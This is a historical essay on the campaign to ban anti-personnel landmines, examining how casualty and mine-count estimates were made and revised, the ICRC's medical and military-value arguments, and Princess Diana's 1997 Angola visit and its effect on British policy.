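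After a war the risk tends to fall. Kosovo is a useful example of how fast, because most of its refugees went home within weeks of the end of the fighting in June 1999 and the population changed much less afterwards. Landmine Monitor's 2004 report gave a total of 512 recorded casualties there from mines and other unexploded weapons, with only 15 from 2002 and 19 from 2003. Nearly all the others must have come in the first two and a half years, at an average of about 15 a month. For a population of roughly two million, the rate fell from about nine casualties per 100,000 people a year to fewer than one.

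People had presumably learned which fields to avoid, and deminers had cleared the worst places first. Casualties also fell in Cambodia, but more slowly. New casualties there halved between 1996 and 1997, to 1,369, and fell to about 1,200 in 1999, according to SEAsite's *Landmines in Cambodia*. In Laos, mine casualties peaked during the war of 1964 to 1973, according to *Population trends related to injury from explosive munitions in Lao PDR (1964–2008)*.

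A casualty rate from a country at war is therefore a poor basis for estimating casualties there five years later, and a rate from one district may not apply to the next. *Public health, conflict and human rights* describes a later study in Afghanistan in which researchers visited all 747 communities they suspected the coalition had attacked. Two-thirds had no deaths from mines or unexploded ordnance.

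### Over 100 million mines

Estimates of how many mines lay in the ground came from governments and the United Nations. The US State Department published *Hidden Killers* in 1993 and a second edition in January 1994. Campaigners used these official sources. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (1993), for example, drew on the first edition and on the organization's own field research.

Later writers repeated these numbers. *The Consequence of Land Mines on Public Health*, by Kakar, Bassani and colleagues, most of them from the World Health Organization, gave 110 million mines in 64 countries. *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, gave about 120 million in 71 countries. Official estimates ranged from 60 million to 200 million. Landmine Monitor remarked in its first annual report, in 1999, that people had repeated and reprinted these early estimates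 until they "became 'reality'".

Deminers and surveyors then began to check some of the numbers on the ground. The estimate for Kuwait after the Gulf War was about 7 million mines, but the total after the main clearance programmes was 1.7 million. Egypt supposedly had 23 million, more than any other country. A survey suggested that this figure included every kind of leftover munition, not just mines, and historical records pointed to about 2 million mines. If the world total included the original Egyptian figure, this correction alone lowered it by about 21 million.

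In September 1998 the State Department cut its worldwide landmine estimate from 80–110 million to 60–70 million. Eric Newsom, the official who presented the new report, admitted that until a few years earlier people had been making "best guesses", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *New US Estimate of Scale of Landmines Crisis* (1998). The new figure was still a guess, though a better one. The State Department had revised its estimates for 12 badly affected countries, and it seems to have reduced the total for the rest of the world in proportion. Landmine Monitor calculated the result as 59.7 to 69.4 million, which is more precise than the method justifies.

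By 2001 the State Department had lowered its estimate to 45–50 million landmines (Kellerhals 2001, *Fatalities From Landmines Drop Dramatically Worldwide*). Croll, a former British bomb-disposal officer, thinks there are about 5 million, but according to HistoryNet his only evidence is what deminers in the field have told him.

Chris Giannou, medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign to ban anti-personnel mines, was one of the bluntest critics of the global estimates. In *Antipersonnel landmines*, Giannou (1997) listed three common claims and called them all fictions. The *British Medical Journal* published the article on 29 November 1997, four days before the treaty opened for signature. One of the claims was that over 100 million mines lay buried in more than 70 countries. Giannou wrote that nobody knew how many there were and that the number hardly mattered, because a square kilometre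 of farmland in Angola is useless to a farmer whether it holds ten mines or ten million.

In Mozambique, for example, about 10,000 people had abandoned a village because they believed it was mined. Deminers from Norwegian People's Aid spent three months there in 1996 and found four mines.

Giannou also rejected the claim that most victims are civilians. He wrote that during most wars of the time, most mine victims were military, while afterwards nearly all were civilians or people clearing mines. The surveys broadly support him. In Bosnia, over half the incidents were military while the war continued. In Mozambique, where most fighting had ended in 1992, two-thirds of all victims, including those from the war years, were civilians.

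The third fiction he described was that only a lack of money prevented people from dealing with mines. He thought a bigger obstacle was that people didn't know where mines did the most harm, and money spent without that knowledge could easily go to the wrong places.

### 24,000 casualties a year

Giannou explained how the ICRC had arrived at its estimate of an average of 24,000 people killed or wounded each year. Its staff took statistics from hospitals and limb-fitting workshops in several countries, added internal reports, and extrapolated from published studies. He acknowledged that "we do not know the total number of casualties," but believed the estimate was conservative.

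Campaigners often turned the figure into a rate that was easier to remember. A year has 525,600 minutes, and

525,600 / 24,000 = 21.9

so 24,000 casualties a year means one person every 22 minutes. The calculation is correct, but it makes a rough extrapolation sound like something that somebody has timed.

The ICRC was inconsistent about how cautious the estimate was. Its *Basic Facts* put the toll at between 1,000 and 2,000 people a month, or 12,000 to 24,000 a year. That makes 24,000 the upper limit, whereas Giannou thought the true number was probably higher. CDC cites *Hidden Killers* for 2,000 casualties a month and divides them into 800 deaths and 1,200 injuries. Kakar and colleagues gave a higher total of nearly 10,000 deaths and at least 20,000 injuries a year.

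By 1999 the usual figure had risen from 24,000 a year to 26,000. The increase does not seem to come from a new survey. Some material from these years gave the toll as 500 people a week, or 26,000 a year. Since 24,000 a year is about 462 a week, someone may have rounded that up to 500.

Global estimates may well be wrong in either direction. The household survey in Mozambique suggests that totals based on hospitals are too low. But doctors collect statistics where there are many victims, so extrapolating from those places tends to overestimate the world total. If mines took limbs from 6,000 Cambodians in 1990 and killed almost as many, Cambodia alone had nearly 12,000 casualties that year, half the later estimate for the entire world. In 1997 it had 1,369, so a world estimate that included Cambodia's worst years would have been badly out of date by the time states signed the treaty.

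### What Landmine Monitor counts

Since 1999 Landmine Monitor has collected individual reports of casualties instead of estimating a total. Its researchers gather these reports from databases, government and hospital records, news reports, surveys and interviews. For 2003 they found at least 8,065 new casualties, fewer than 14% of them military. For the ten years to the end of 2008, Landmine Monitor (2009) gives a total of 73,576 casualties, an average of about 7,400 a year.

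| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 24,000 a year | ICRC estimate, mid-1990s |
| 26,000 a year | Estimate in general use in 1999 |
| 15,000–20,000 a year | Landmine Monitor's estimate in 2004, including unreported casualties |
| 8,065 | Casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded for 2003 |
| 7,400 a year | Average that Landmine Monitor recorded, 1999–2008 |

The difference between the earlier estimates and the recorded figures is not a reliable measure of progress. The U.S. State Department's *Protecting Lives, Restoring Livelihoods* (2004) nonetheless reported that casualties had dropped from a "generally accepted estimate" of 26,000 a year to less than half of that in 2002. Kellerhals, writing for the US government's news service, had already made a similar comparison and called the figures fatalities, although most of the 26,000 were injuries.

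The comparison is wrong because the figure of 26,000 was meant to include unreported casualties, while the later figure of 8,065 leaves them out. A drop from 26,000 to 8,065 is a fall of 69%. Comparing the two estimates, 26,000 and 15,000–20,000, gives a fall of between 23% and 42%. Casualties very likely fell, but the available numbers do not show that they fell by two-thirds.

The two series also cover different things. Landmine Monitor includes people injured by unexploded ordnance, and its ten-year total includes casualties from some improvised explosive devices. Its count is therefore broader than an estimate for mines alone, but still too low because it misses cases. In Ethiopia, for example, one organisation reported 39 casualties for 2003 from the two regions it covered, while a more thorough survey found 297.

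Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in danger. Chad's recorded casualties fell from 200 in 2002 to 18 in 2003 because nobody was collecting the data properly. The number rose in Azerbaijan and several other countries, largely because collection had improved. The health ministry in Chechnya had reported 5,695 casualties for 2002, but that figure covered every kind of war injury, and the corrected number for civilians was 383. Giannou had called for a standard information system in 1997. By 2004, 36 of the 66 countries with new casualties had a suitable database, but only 22 could supply figures for the whole year or for all their affected regions.

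Among the casualties of 1999 to 2008 whose fate Landmine Monitor knew, 26% had died. The household surveys found a higher proportion, a third across the four countries and about half in Mozambique. Landmine Monitor's figure is probably lower because many deaths in remote places went unrecorded, though victims may also have been reaching hospital faster by then. If a third of casualties had died, and the count of 51,711 injured was complete, there would have been about 8,000 more deaths than the 17,867 on record.

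### Did the weak totals damage the case for a ban?

The inflated number of mines did some harm, mainly to clearance. In 1993 deminers removed about 100,000 mines worldwide. At that rate, clearing 110 million would take 1,100 years, a calculation that both Kakar and colleagues and Andersson and colleagues repeated. If a government believed this, it had little reason to pay for demining. When the State Department lowered its estimate in 1998, Karl Inderfurth, who coordinated American demining policy, predicted that the world could solve the problem by 2010. His prediction was too optimistic, but it gave donors a target.

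The case for a ban depended much less on the totals. Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights called for one in 1991, two years before the first *Hidden Killers*, based on evidence from a single country. That September, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who led Cambodia's transitional council, read their report's conclusions and added a call for a worldwide ban to his speech at the United Nations. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that the aim was to show that mines were as "inherently indiscriminate" as chemical and biological weapons. That claim is about how mines work and does not depend on whether there are 5 million or 100 million of them.

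There is no sign that the State Department's lower estimate discouraged governments from ratifying the treaty. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify on 16 September 1998, less than two weeks after the department published the estimate, and this triggered the treaty's entry into force. Another 31 states ratified by the end of March 1999. This is only modest evidence, because many of them had probably decided long before. Not all the errors favoured the campaign. The common estimate for military stockpiles was 100 million mines, but the stockpiles Landmine Monitor's researchers could find added up to more than 250 million.

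One global estimate did matter to the argument for a ban. In the mid-1990s the United Nations and the US government estimated that armies and rebels laid 2.5 million new mines a year while deminers removed 80,000. Andersson and colleagues reasoned from this imbalance that clearance and warning programmes could only be "a holding strategy" and that the laying had to stop. The 2.5 million figure was as uncertain as the other estimates. But even if the experts had overestimated it fourfold, as they did with the mines in Kuwait, people were still laying about eight mines for every one that deminers removed.

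## How the medical evidence reached governments, 1991 to 1996

Hospital records and household surveys showed that mines kept injuring civilians, but counting amputees could not settle what governments should do. Between 1991 and 1996, ICRC staff and campaigners used the injuries to argue for a ban, reasoning as doctors do about epidemics. Few defence ministries denied the casualties, but most still wanted to keep the weapon, so the dispute became as much about military value as about medicine.

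### The argument from public health

In his report on assistance for mine victims, Coupland calls mine injuries an epidemic and reasons from there. He and his ICRC colleagues spread the argument over several papers, but it comes down to five steps:

1. The injuries follow from the weapon's design.
2. Many victims are civilians, and mines injure many of them after the war has ended.
3. Treating them takes more than a poor country's health system can give.
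4. Governments therefore have to prevent the injuries as well as treat them.
5. Prevention requires a ban on the weapon, not just rules on its use.

The amount of explosive in a mine is good evidence about its design. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study of the weapon's military value, the Canadian C3 mine contained 9.4 grams and the Soviet PMN1 contained 240. In the late 1950s, British engineers developed a mine that fired a rifle bullet, which would have disabled a soldier with a cleaner wound, but nobody produced it. Designers evidently had some choice about how badly a mine would injure people. That makes the design evidence less useful as a reason for a ban, because a government could respond by limiting the charge.

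The civilian victims are a better reason, since a farmer can set off a small mine, like a large one, as easily as a soldier can. Yet Coupland thought the campaign's focus on civilians had drawn attention away from soldiers, whom the law also protects against "superfluous injury". In 1996 he acknowledged that supporters of a ban had been unable to prove that mines broke this rule.

The cost of treatment is easier to demonstrate. *Toward a global ban on landmines*, an article in the ICRC's journal, quotes Alain Garachon, who ran the organisation's rehabilitation programme, on a child who steps on a mine at the age of ten. With another 40 or 50 years to live, the child will need about 25 artificial legs at $125 each:

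25 × $125 = $3,125

Garachon was thinking of countries where people earned $10 to $15 a month. The figures in *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995) imply that the artificial legs would cost between 17 and 26 years of that income. Treatment also cannot help people who die before they reach a surgeon. If these points are accepted, the need for prevention is hard to dispute.

Coupland listed three kinds of prevention: warning people, clearing mines and banning them. He wrote that no single measure would be enough.

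### Could anything short of a ban have worked?

Mines already in the ground had to be cleared whether or not governments agreed to a ban, but clearance was extremely slow. In 1994 the United Nations had about 5,000 mine clearers in the field, who removed some 85,000 mines, or about 17 each. A mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear. The ICRC study also pointed out that it made little sense for a government to pay for clearance while profiting from exports. If a manufacturer made $2 on each mine and paid a tenth of that in tax, the government would have to allow the sale of five million mines to fund a $1 million donation, and clearing those mines would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion.

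Warnings about mines help people who have somewhere safer to go. One of the profiles that Coupland assembled from ICRC records and testimony describes a ten-year-old boy who knew there were mines in the area but went looking for unexploded shells to sell in the market, and lost a foot.

Self-destructing mines were a more serious alternative, and the United States favoured them. These mines blow themselves up after a set time. Some types also need a battery to work, so they go dead when it runs down, even if the timer has failed. According to the ICRC study, the two mechanisms together would leave very few live mines if nearly all mines had them, factories kept strict standards and soldiers laid the mines correctly, but each of these conditions was unlikely to be met in a war. A clearance contractor in Kuwait had reported about 1,700 American-type mines that failed to destroy themselves on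 time. The study does not say how many the aircraft had dropped, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from this figure, but it does show that the mechanism could fail. If even a few live mines remain, deminers have to search the whole area as slowly as any other minefield.

Price was a bigger obstacle than reliability. Poor armies and rebel groups would have kept buying cheap, long-lived mines, and tens of millions of these were already in storage. Governments that could not make the new fuzes noticed that the proposed rule would ban their mines but allow those of richer countries.

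The remaining option was stricter rules on use. The CCW's original mines protocol did not cover civil wars, where armies and rebels laid most of the mines, and only 57 states had joined the convention by the end of 1995. Negotiators extended the protocol to civil wars in 1996. But minefield markings were hard to maintain in poorer countries, where villagers took the fence posts and wire for their houses and animal pens, and the large plastic signs for roofing. In many places, painted stones were the only markers that people did not take.

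Rules on mine use worked between India and Pakistan. Both armies mapped the minefields they laid in their wars, exchanged the maps and removed the mines soon afterwards, and civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. However, these were short wars between disciplined armies, and the minefields lay on good farmland that both countries wanted back.

The ICRC study argued that a ban would affect even rebel commanders who ignored it, as they ignored the rules on marking. According to the study, almost all mines in civil wars originally came from manufacturing countries, which had designed them for their own armies. If those armies gave mines up, the supply would shrink. Rebels could still make their own, as they did in El Salvador, but homemade mines tended to be fewer, less reliable and shorter-lived. The case for a ban over rules therefore depends heavily on a claim about the arms trade,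 which surgeons' records could not test.

### From the medical journals to the ICRC's call for a ban

In December 1991, the *British Medical Journal* published Coupland and Korver's study in the same issue as an editorial on mine injuries by Rae McGrath and Eric Stover, whose report on Cambodia had called for a ban three months earlier. Doctors could therefore read the surgeons' figures alongside the views of two people who wanted to use such figures politically.

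In April 1993 the ICRC's medical division brought 60 people to Montreux, Switzerland, to discuss mines, including military officers, diplomats, lawyers, doctors and mine clearers. It also invited manufacturers, who did not reply. Coupland and Russbach report that the participants agreed that someone urgently had to weigh the military value of mines against the harm they did to people and society. They also agreed that objective data were lacking on how far armies and rebels used mines to terrorise civilians. They disagreed on a remedy, with several saying that only a total ban would be enough, while others saw a ban as a distant goal and wanted to begin with mines that detectors could not find or that had no self-destruct mechanism.

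In January 1994 the ICRC asked military experts from various countries for their views on anti-personnel mines. They generally agreed that the mines were necessary, because any replacement would take more resources and risk more soldiers' lives. They acknowledged the civilian suffering but blamed it largely on irregular forces.

The next month the ICRC decided to support a total ban anyway, and its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for one publicly. According to the ICRC's *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines* (1997), the call was based on what its medical staff had seen around the world. Medical evidence had clearly changed the institution's policy. But the ICRC also declared in 1994 that the human cost of mines far outweighed their limited military utility, and it had very little evidence that their utility was limited. Its own experts had just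 told it the opposite, and it did not commission a study of the question until later.

The campaigning groups both used and produced evidence. Coupland and Russbach mention that the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which was coordinating the campaign for a ban, had begun studying the effects of mines in four countries. This study seems to have led to the household survey that Andersson and colleagues published in 1995. The foundation's involvement is a reason to read the survey's methods closely, but not to dismiss its results.

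### The CCW review and the public campaign

At France's suggestion, CCW members met to revise the rules on mines, first in Vienna in September and October 1995 and then twice in Geneva in 1996. Many delegations came to protect mines that their countries used or made. According to the ICRC study, they wanted either to have these weapons declared consistent with the protocol or to have the protocol changed to allow them.

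The Vienna session failed to agree on mines, but it prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people. Coupland thought that the "abhorrent" idea of deliberately blinding soldiers had helped bring about the laser ban. Blinding lasers had hardly any recorded victims, compared with tens of thousands for mines, which states refused to ban. A likely reason is that armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers, whereas mines had been in their manuals for decades.

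The ICRC responded with an advertising campaign designed by the London agency Abbott Mead Vickers BBDO. *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, a book about the ICRC's role, describes the campaign as the organisation's first of its kind and puts its potential audience at more than 700 million. That figure includes everyone who might have seen an advertisement, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. At the launch, according to the ICRC, Sommaruga complained that most military powers, "North and South", still resisted giving up mines.

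Yves Sandoz, the ICRC's director of law and principles, said in *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* that nearly half of the 51 participating states supported a total ban by the final session, in spring 1996. Under the consensus rule, even a large majority could not have adopted a ban. Sandoz calculated that the new requirements on detectable and self-destructing mines would take full effect in 11 or 12 years, presumably because the nine-year deferral would begin only when the protocol came into force. One speaker in the United Nations summary record called nine years excessive. The American delegate said that the United States would observe the restrictions as fully as possible from the start.

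### The study of military value

*Friend or Foe?* was the ICRC's attempt to answer the defence ministries on military grounds. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, and the historian Geoffrey Best searched the major military libraries for evidence of what mines had achieved. They found very little. Armies had assumed for decades that mines were valuable, but apparently hardly anyone had studied whether they were.

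Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. Rhodesia laid a belt of mines 25 metres wide along its border in the 1970s, and guerrillas dug through it with shovels in about two hours. The army widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but the guerrillas still got through. In 1991, American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through Iraqi positions, but the 1st Infantry Division took two. Mines also injured the soldiers who laid them and restricted their movements. In the Korean War, Australian troops suffered five casualties in an unmarked minefield that Canadians had laid, and Chinese soldiers regularly dug up United Nations mines for their own use.

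Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. The endorsements were useful to the campaign because they showed that soldiers disagreed among themselves, but the 55 were not a representative sample of military opinion. Nineteen came from Peru or Slovenia, and none came from the United States, Russia or China. According to the ICRC, ten officers, this time including an American, reaffirmed the study in 2004, but they met at a summit devoted to the Mine Ban Treaty.

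The study has other weaknesses. It used only public sources, and Australia's defence minister objected to its claim that none of the armies in Vietnam had kept full records of their minefields. It also judged mines by a hard test, since few weapons decide a war by themselves and most armies claimed only that mines delayed attackers and saved some of their own soldiers. General Sir Hugh Beach, a former Royal Engineer who supported a ban, told a British parliamentary committee that these effects were marginal but "not negligible". He thought they were not worth the suffering mines caused.

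The best evidence came from inside the American military establishment. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said he knew of no case in Korea, Southeast Asia, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had really steered enemy forces to a place where they were destroyed. In 1994 the Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, concluded that anti-personnel mines would be highly useful only under the demanding assumptions that attackers would get close to the defenders' positions, leave their vehicles and fight on foot, separately from their armour.

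### The American case on Korea

The US Army called mines a "force multiplier", meaning that they let a smaller force hold more ground. Its most persuasive example was Korea, where the North had a very large army and Seoul lies only about 50 kilometres from the border. Even a short delay might give the defenders time to bring up reinforcements. In May 1996 President Clinton announced that American forces would stop using mines without self-destruct mechanisms except in Korea and for training.

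Korea also nearly meets the conditions in the Pentagon's study, because the defenders expected infantry in large numbers. Blagden's history still gives some reason for doubt, because Chinese infantry in the Korean War often accepted the losses and crossed the minefields, while shelling and rain destroyed the fences. After the armistice the shelling stopped, which made minefields easier to maintain, and the border was guarded and largely closed to civilians. The officers who endorsed *Friend or Foe?* said that a border minefield needs constant observation and direct fire to have any effect, and in Korea it could have both. Few farmers walked there, so the mines probably killed and injured fewer people.

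The American claim about Korea was a reasonable argument for an exception there, but it gave little reason to oppose a ban elsewhere. The exception would also have been difficult to confine to Korea, because Finland's defence ministry considered mines essential for defending its own territory against invasion. If negotiators had accepted the American claim, they would have had trouble refusing the Finnish one.

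Governments began to act before anyone had settled how giving up mines would affect their armed forces. In October 1999, nearly two years after Canada signed the treaty, Friesen was still trying to determine the effect on Canada's land forces for the country's defence department (*Historical Uses Study*, 1999).

### Which governments acted on the evidence

By early 1996, Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had renounced or suspended their own use of anti-personnel mines. The ICRC says that all five decided the mines' human cost far outweighed their military value. But this is an advocate's summary, and it quotes none of the five governments on casualties. Some decisions are better documented in the public record than others.

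| Decision | Documented link to casualties |
|---|---|
| United States extends its ban on mine exports, 1993 | Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, tied export restraint to the "devastating consequences" of indiscriminate use |
| United States passes a law suspending most use for a year from 1999 | A Senate subcommittee heard evidence on civilian victims in May 1994 |
| Philippines renounces use, December 1995 | Indirect: the armed forces cited mobility and the need to keep villagers' support |
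| Belgium bans mines, March 1995; Switzerland renounces use, November 1995 | None beyond the ICRC's summary |

The American law is the clearest example of casualty evidence reaching legislators. At the 1994 hearing, the United Nations testified that mines were at least ten times more likely to hurt a civilian after a war than a soldier during it. The ICRC study repeats this ratio, citing only the hearing. Senator Patrick Leahy and Congressman Lane Evans later sponsored the law, which passed in early 1996 with exceptions for international borders and demilitarised zones. The testimony plausibly helped, though the hearing alone does not prove it.

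The same evidence did not persuade the Clinton administration to support a ban. Six weeks after the hearing, the secretaries of state and defence wrote to Leahy opposing a bill to end American production of mines. *Toward a global ban on landmines* records that they argued the bill would weaken their position in talks with other countries, but did not dispute the casualties.

The political scientist Richard Price offered an explanation for why some governments did change their position. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), he argued that campaigners can change what officials think their country's interests are. They did this partly by connecting mines with weapons that governments already considered illegitimate, such as poison gas. Aryeh Neier, who led the Soros Foundation, had advised campaigners in 1993 to "stigmatize" mines this way. Campaigners also shifted the burden of proof by making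 governments explain why they needed mines, and *Friend or Foe?* showed how little research governments had to draw on.

Rutherford (2000), a mine survivor and campaigner, supports much of this account in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*. He argues that private groups first used striking statistics and victims' stories to make governments see mines as an important problem, then changed governments' views of the weapon's legality and usefulness. The statistics were sometimes wrong. For example, Rutherford writes that mines kill more than 24,000 people a year, but the ICRC's figure included both killed and wounded.

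A simpler alternative to Price's account is that states followed their ordinary national interests. None of the five states that gave up mines early expected a mass infantry attack across its border, while Finland, Russia, China and, because of Korea, the United States thought they had more to lose. These interests explain fairly well which states moved first, but not why they moved in the mid-1990s, since Belgium had no more need for mines in 1992 than in 1995. The end of the Cold War probably contributed. Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian diplomat central to the treaty talks, recalled that the arms control agenda was bare at the time, which left negotiators free to take up mines. Persuasion seems most likely to have worked on governments that had little to lose by agreeing, of which there were many in 1996.

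### Canada's invitation

*Friend or Foe?* listed 23 states in favour of a global ban, and by May 1996 there were more than 40. The list may have been up to a year out of date, so the rise was not necessarily sudden, but support was clearly growing while the CCW talks were failing. The UN General Assembly had called in 1994 and 1995 for the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines, wording that governments could endorse while still buying mines.

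On 5 October 1996, at the end of the Ottawa conference, Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return to the city and sign a landmine ban by the end of 1997. He had not cleared the announcement with the other delegations, and several were annoyed. In December the General Assembly urged states to negotiate a ban, with no votes against and ten abstentions, but its resolution set no deadline.

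## Princess Diana's visit to Angola in January 1997

Three months after Axworthy set his deadline, Diana, Princess of Wales, flew to Angola with the British Red Cross and called for a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines. The surgeons and deminers she met there had known about the casualties for years but had never reached an audience as large as hers. She died that August, the day before governments met in Oslo to negotiate the treaty. Some campaigners have credited her with the treaty ever since.

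### The journey and the minefield

Diana had resigned her posts with the British Red Cross in July 1996 but stayed in touch with the charity, which organised the trip (British Red Cross, 2021). McCann writes in *Detonating the Media* that the journalist Bill Deedes and Mike Whitlam, the charity's director general, were two of the people who interested her in mines. McCann runs communications for the HALO Trust, the British mine-clearing charity that took her into the minefield. In ITV News' *Mike Whitlam* (2017), Whitlam said he had hoped people would support the campaign if they saw that she was "prepared to put her life at risk".

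In a 1998 Commons debate, the Labour MP Ann Clwyd said Diana had told her that she first wanted to visit Cambodia, but that the Foreign Office thought it unsafe (Hansard, *Landmines Bill*, 1998). McCann writes that the Red Cross also considered Bosnia and Vietnam, and settled on Angola to show how mines endangered civilians. Angola's long civil war had paused, but nobody could be sure how long the pause would last.

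Angola's mine problem was already well known. In *Angola* (1997), a press note dated 13 January, Amnesty International said the country held the world "record" for amputations caused by mines. Diana later put the rate at one amputee for every 334 Angolans, or about 30,000 people in a population of ten million. The record is doubtful, because Cobey's figure for Cambodia was higher, at one in 236. But the need in Angola was clear, since the ICRC had fitted 9,200 Angolan amputees with artificial limbs between 1979 and 1996, fewer than a third of 30,000.

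On arrival, Diana said she hoped to "focus world attention" on a neglected issue (Anglican Communion News Service, *Princess of Wales Speaks out on Landmines*, 1997). About 90 foreign journalists came with her. In Luanda, the capital, she visited a hospital and an ICRC limb workshop, where photographers took pictures of her with Sandra Tigica, a 13-year-old who had lost a leg. On 15 January she flew to Kuito, where her hosts warned her not to step off the tarmac, and then to Huambo.

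The minefield at Huambo protected an army supply depot, and HALO's deminers had cleared a narrow lane through it. Paul Heslop, who ran HALO's work in Angola, told Diana to stand still if she was unsure whether the ground was safe. She put on an armoured vest and a visor, walked down the lane and pressed a button to set off a charge beside a mine. "One down, 17 million to go," she said, according to an account that Heslop gave to the BBC and that WGBH published. WGBH calls the mine a dummy, while McCann says only that she blew up a mine. Some photographers had missed the shot, so she walked the lane again.

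Heslop had told Diana's bodyguards that this was the one part of the trip they did not need to worry about. She was therefore in much less danger than the pictures suggested, and less than Whitlam's hopes for them implied, though the people living around the minefield were in real danger.

### British policy and the "loose cannon" remark

John Major's Conservative government already said it wanted a global ban. David Davis, answering for the Foreign Office in Hansard (1997), listed the policies the government had announced in April 1996: support for a total ban as soon as possible, severe limits on British use, the destruction of nearly half the stockpile and an end to all exports. The export ban changed little in practice. Britain had not exported anti-personnel mines since about the mid-1980s, according to the G8 Research Centre, and one Conservative MP put the last export in 1982.

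The government differed from the campaigners on two points. It wanted to keep self-destructing "smart" mines for the time being, although Red Cross experts told The Independent that the mechanism failed at least 10% of the time. It also preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, hoping to reach the countries that exported or misused mines. Labour, then in opposition, favoured a complete ban on British trade and manufacture. Diana endorsed the government's stated aim when she called for a worldwide ban, but her words sounded more like Labour's.

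Two newspapers then quoted an unnamed minister who called her ill-advised and unrealistic. As reprinted in *Di hits political minefield* (Smithers and Bowcott, 1997), the minister said, "We do not need a loose cannon like her." Suspicion fell first on Nicholas Soames, the armed forces minister, who denied it, and then on Earl Howe, a junior defence minister in the House of Lords. Howe admitted having lunch with two journalists but said he did not recognise the words, according to The Irish Times' *Tory calls princess a loose cannon*. Later accounts, including the BBC text in Macau Daily Times' *Princess Diana sparks landmines row*, attribute the remark to him. They may well be right, but the attribution depends on a conversation at an off-the-record lunch.

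Other Conservatives criticised her openly. Brown (1997), in *Government denies spiking Diana's guns*, reported that Peter Viggers, a former minister, compared her campaign to Brigitte Bardot's support for stray cats. Labour publicised its own policy. Clwyd (1997) proposed a Commons motion, *Landmines (No. 2)*, that congratulated Diana and condemned the government's "churlish response", and 72 MPs signed it. Another motion, *Diana, Princess Of Wales, And A World-Wide Ban On Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Alton, 1997), urged the government to campaign for a ban and received 41 signatures.

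The government softened its tone within a day. Malcolm Rifkind, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the government also supported a universal ban and had no disagreement with Diana. A Foreign Office spokesman said officials had briefed her before she left and she was keeping to government policy. Whitlam, who was travelling with her, dismissed the affair as "a bit of mischief". McCann thinks the insult made the visit a bigger story, which seems likely because it gave political reporters a reason to write about mines.

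In a dispatch to London, Roger Hart, the British ambassador to Angola, called the visit a "good start" to Diana's campaign despite the outcry in the British press. The National Archives opened the prime minister's file on the visit in December 2020, according to Wired-Gov's *Prime Minister's files from 1997 released* (2020). Hart wrote that the row had "little local impact", since the Angolan media did not report it, and that the authorities were delighted that their country was getting international attention again. He added that Diana was talking about going on to Vietnam, Cambodia and Kuwait.

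The Jersey Evening Post reported that the dispatch described a perceived stand-off between Diana and the Queen. However, the passages it quotes are about the Red Cross and the government, so someone may have misread "HMG" (Her Majesty's Government) as a reference to the Queen. The HALO Trust's *The walk that changed the world* presents the dispatch as showing "an immediate success", which is stronger than Hart's own words. Ambassadors usually have reason to report that a royal visit went well, and Hart could not judge its effect on opinion in London from Luanda. According to Clwyd, Diana complained that the ambassador did not know what a landmine looked like.

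### From the London speech to the Oslo talks

BBC1 broadcast a film in February in which Diana described the trip. On 12 June she gave a speech in London at a seminar held by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) and the Landmine Survivors Network. The text, *Responding to Landmines* (Spencer, 1997), repeats the usual casualty figures and gives a world total of 110 million mines. That November, Giannou called numbers of this kind a fiction.

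Diana would not describe the injuries she had seen, because in her experience this "turns too many people away from the subject". Coupland and his colleagues, whose readers were mostly doctors, had described the wounds in detail. Diana said that mine victims die or are wounded one at a time, in countries that rarely make the news, so nobody reports what happens to them. Much of the speech was about clearing mines and helping survivors. She wanted a ban, but said that even if the world agreed to one the next day, the mines already in the ground would go on killing people.

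Diana insisted that she was "not a political figure", but politicians kept arguing about her. In June 1997 she withdrew from a meeting with MPs at Westminster after Conservative backbenchers objected. George Foulkes, a minister in the new Labour government, said she should have been able to attend, according to the BBC's *Government Backs Diana in Landmines Row*. In early August, three weeks before her death according to The Spokesman-Review, she went to Bosnia to meet people injured by mines.

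Diana died in a car crash in Paris on 31 August. The Oslo negotiations opened the next day, and she had been due to address them, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *20 years on* (2017). The delegates held a minute's silence. The BBC's *Annan in Mine Ban Talks* reported that Jack Lang, a French politician, suggested naming the treaty after her, and that Norway's foreign minister, Bjørn Tore Godal, urged the conference to make every effort. The delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September, and Britain signed it in Ottawa that December with the first group of states.

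### What changed in British policy

Labour won the general election on 1 May 1997 and announced its new policy on mines three weeks later. According to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1997), the policy included a moratorium on use that ministers could suspend if they judged that going without mines would endanger British forces in a particular operation. They would have to report any such decision to Parliament. The government dropped this exception after the Landmines Act passed in July 1998.

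| | Conservatives, April 1996 | Labour, May 1997 | July 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by British forces | Only on a minister's instruction | Suspended, with an exception | Banned without exception |
| Stocks | Destroy nearly half; keep the rest until there is a global ban or an alternative | Destroy all by 2005 at the latest | Half destroyed |
| Trade and production | No exports | No exports, imports or manufacture | Criminal offence, up to 14 years in prison |
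| Self-destructing mines | Keep for now | Ban with the rest | Banned |
| Negotiations | Conference on Disarmament preferred | Ottawa Process and Conference on Disarmament | Treaty ratified |

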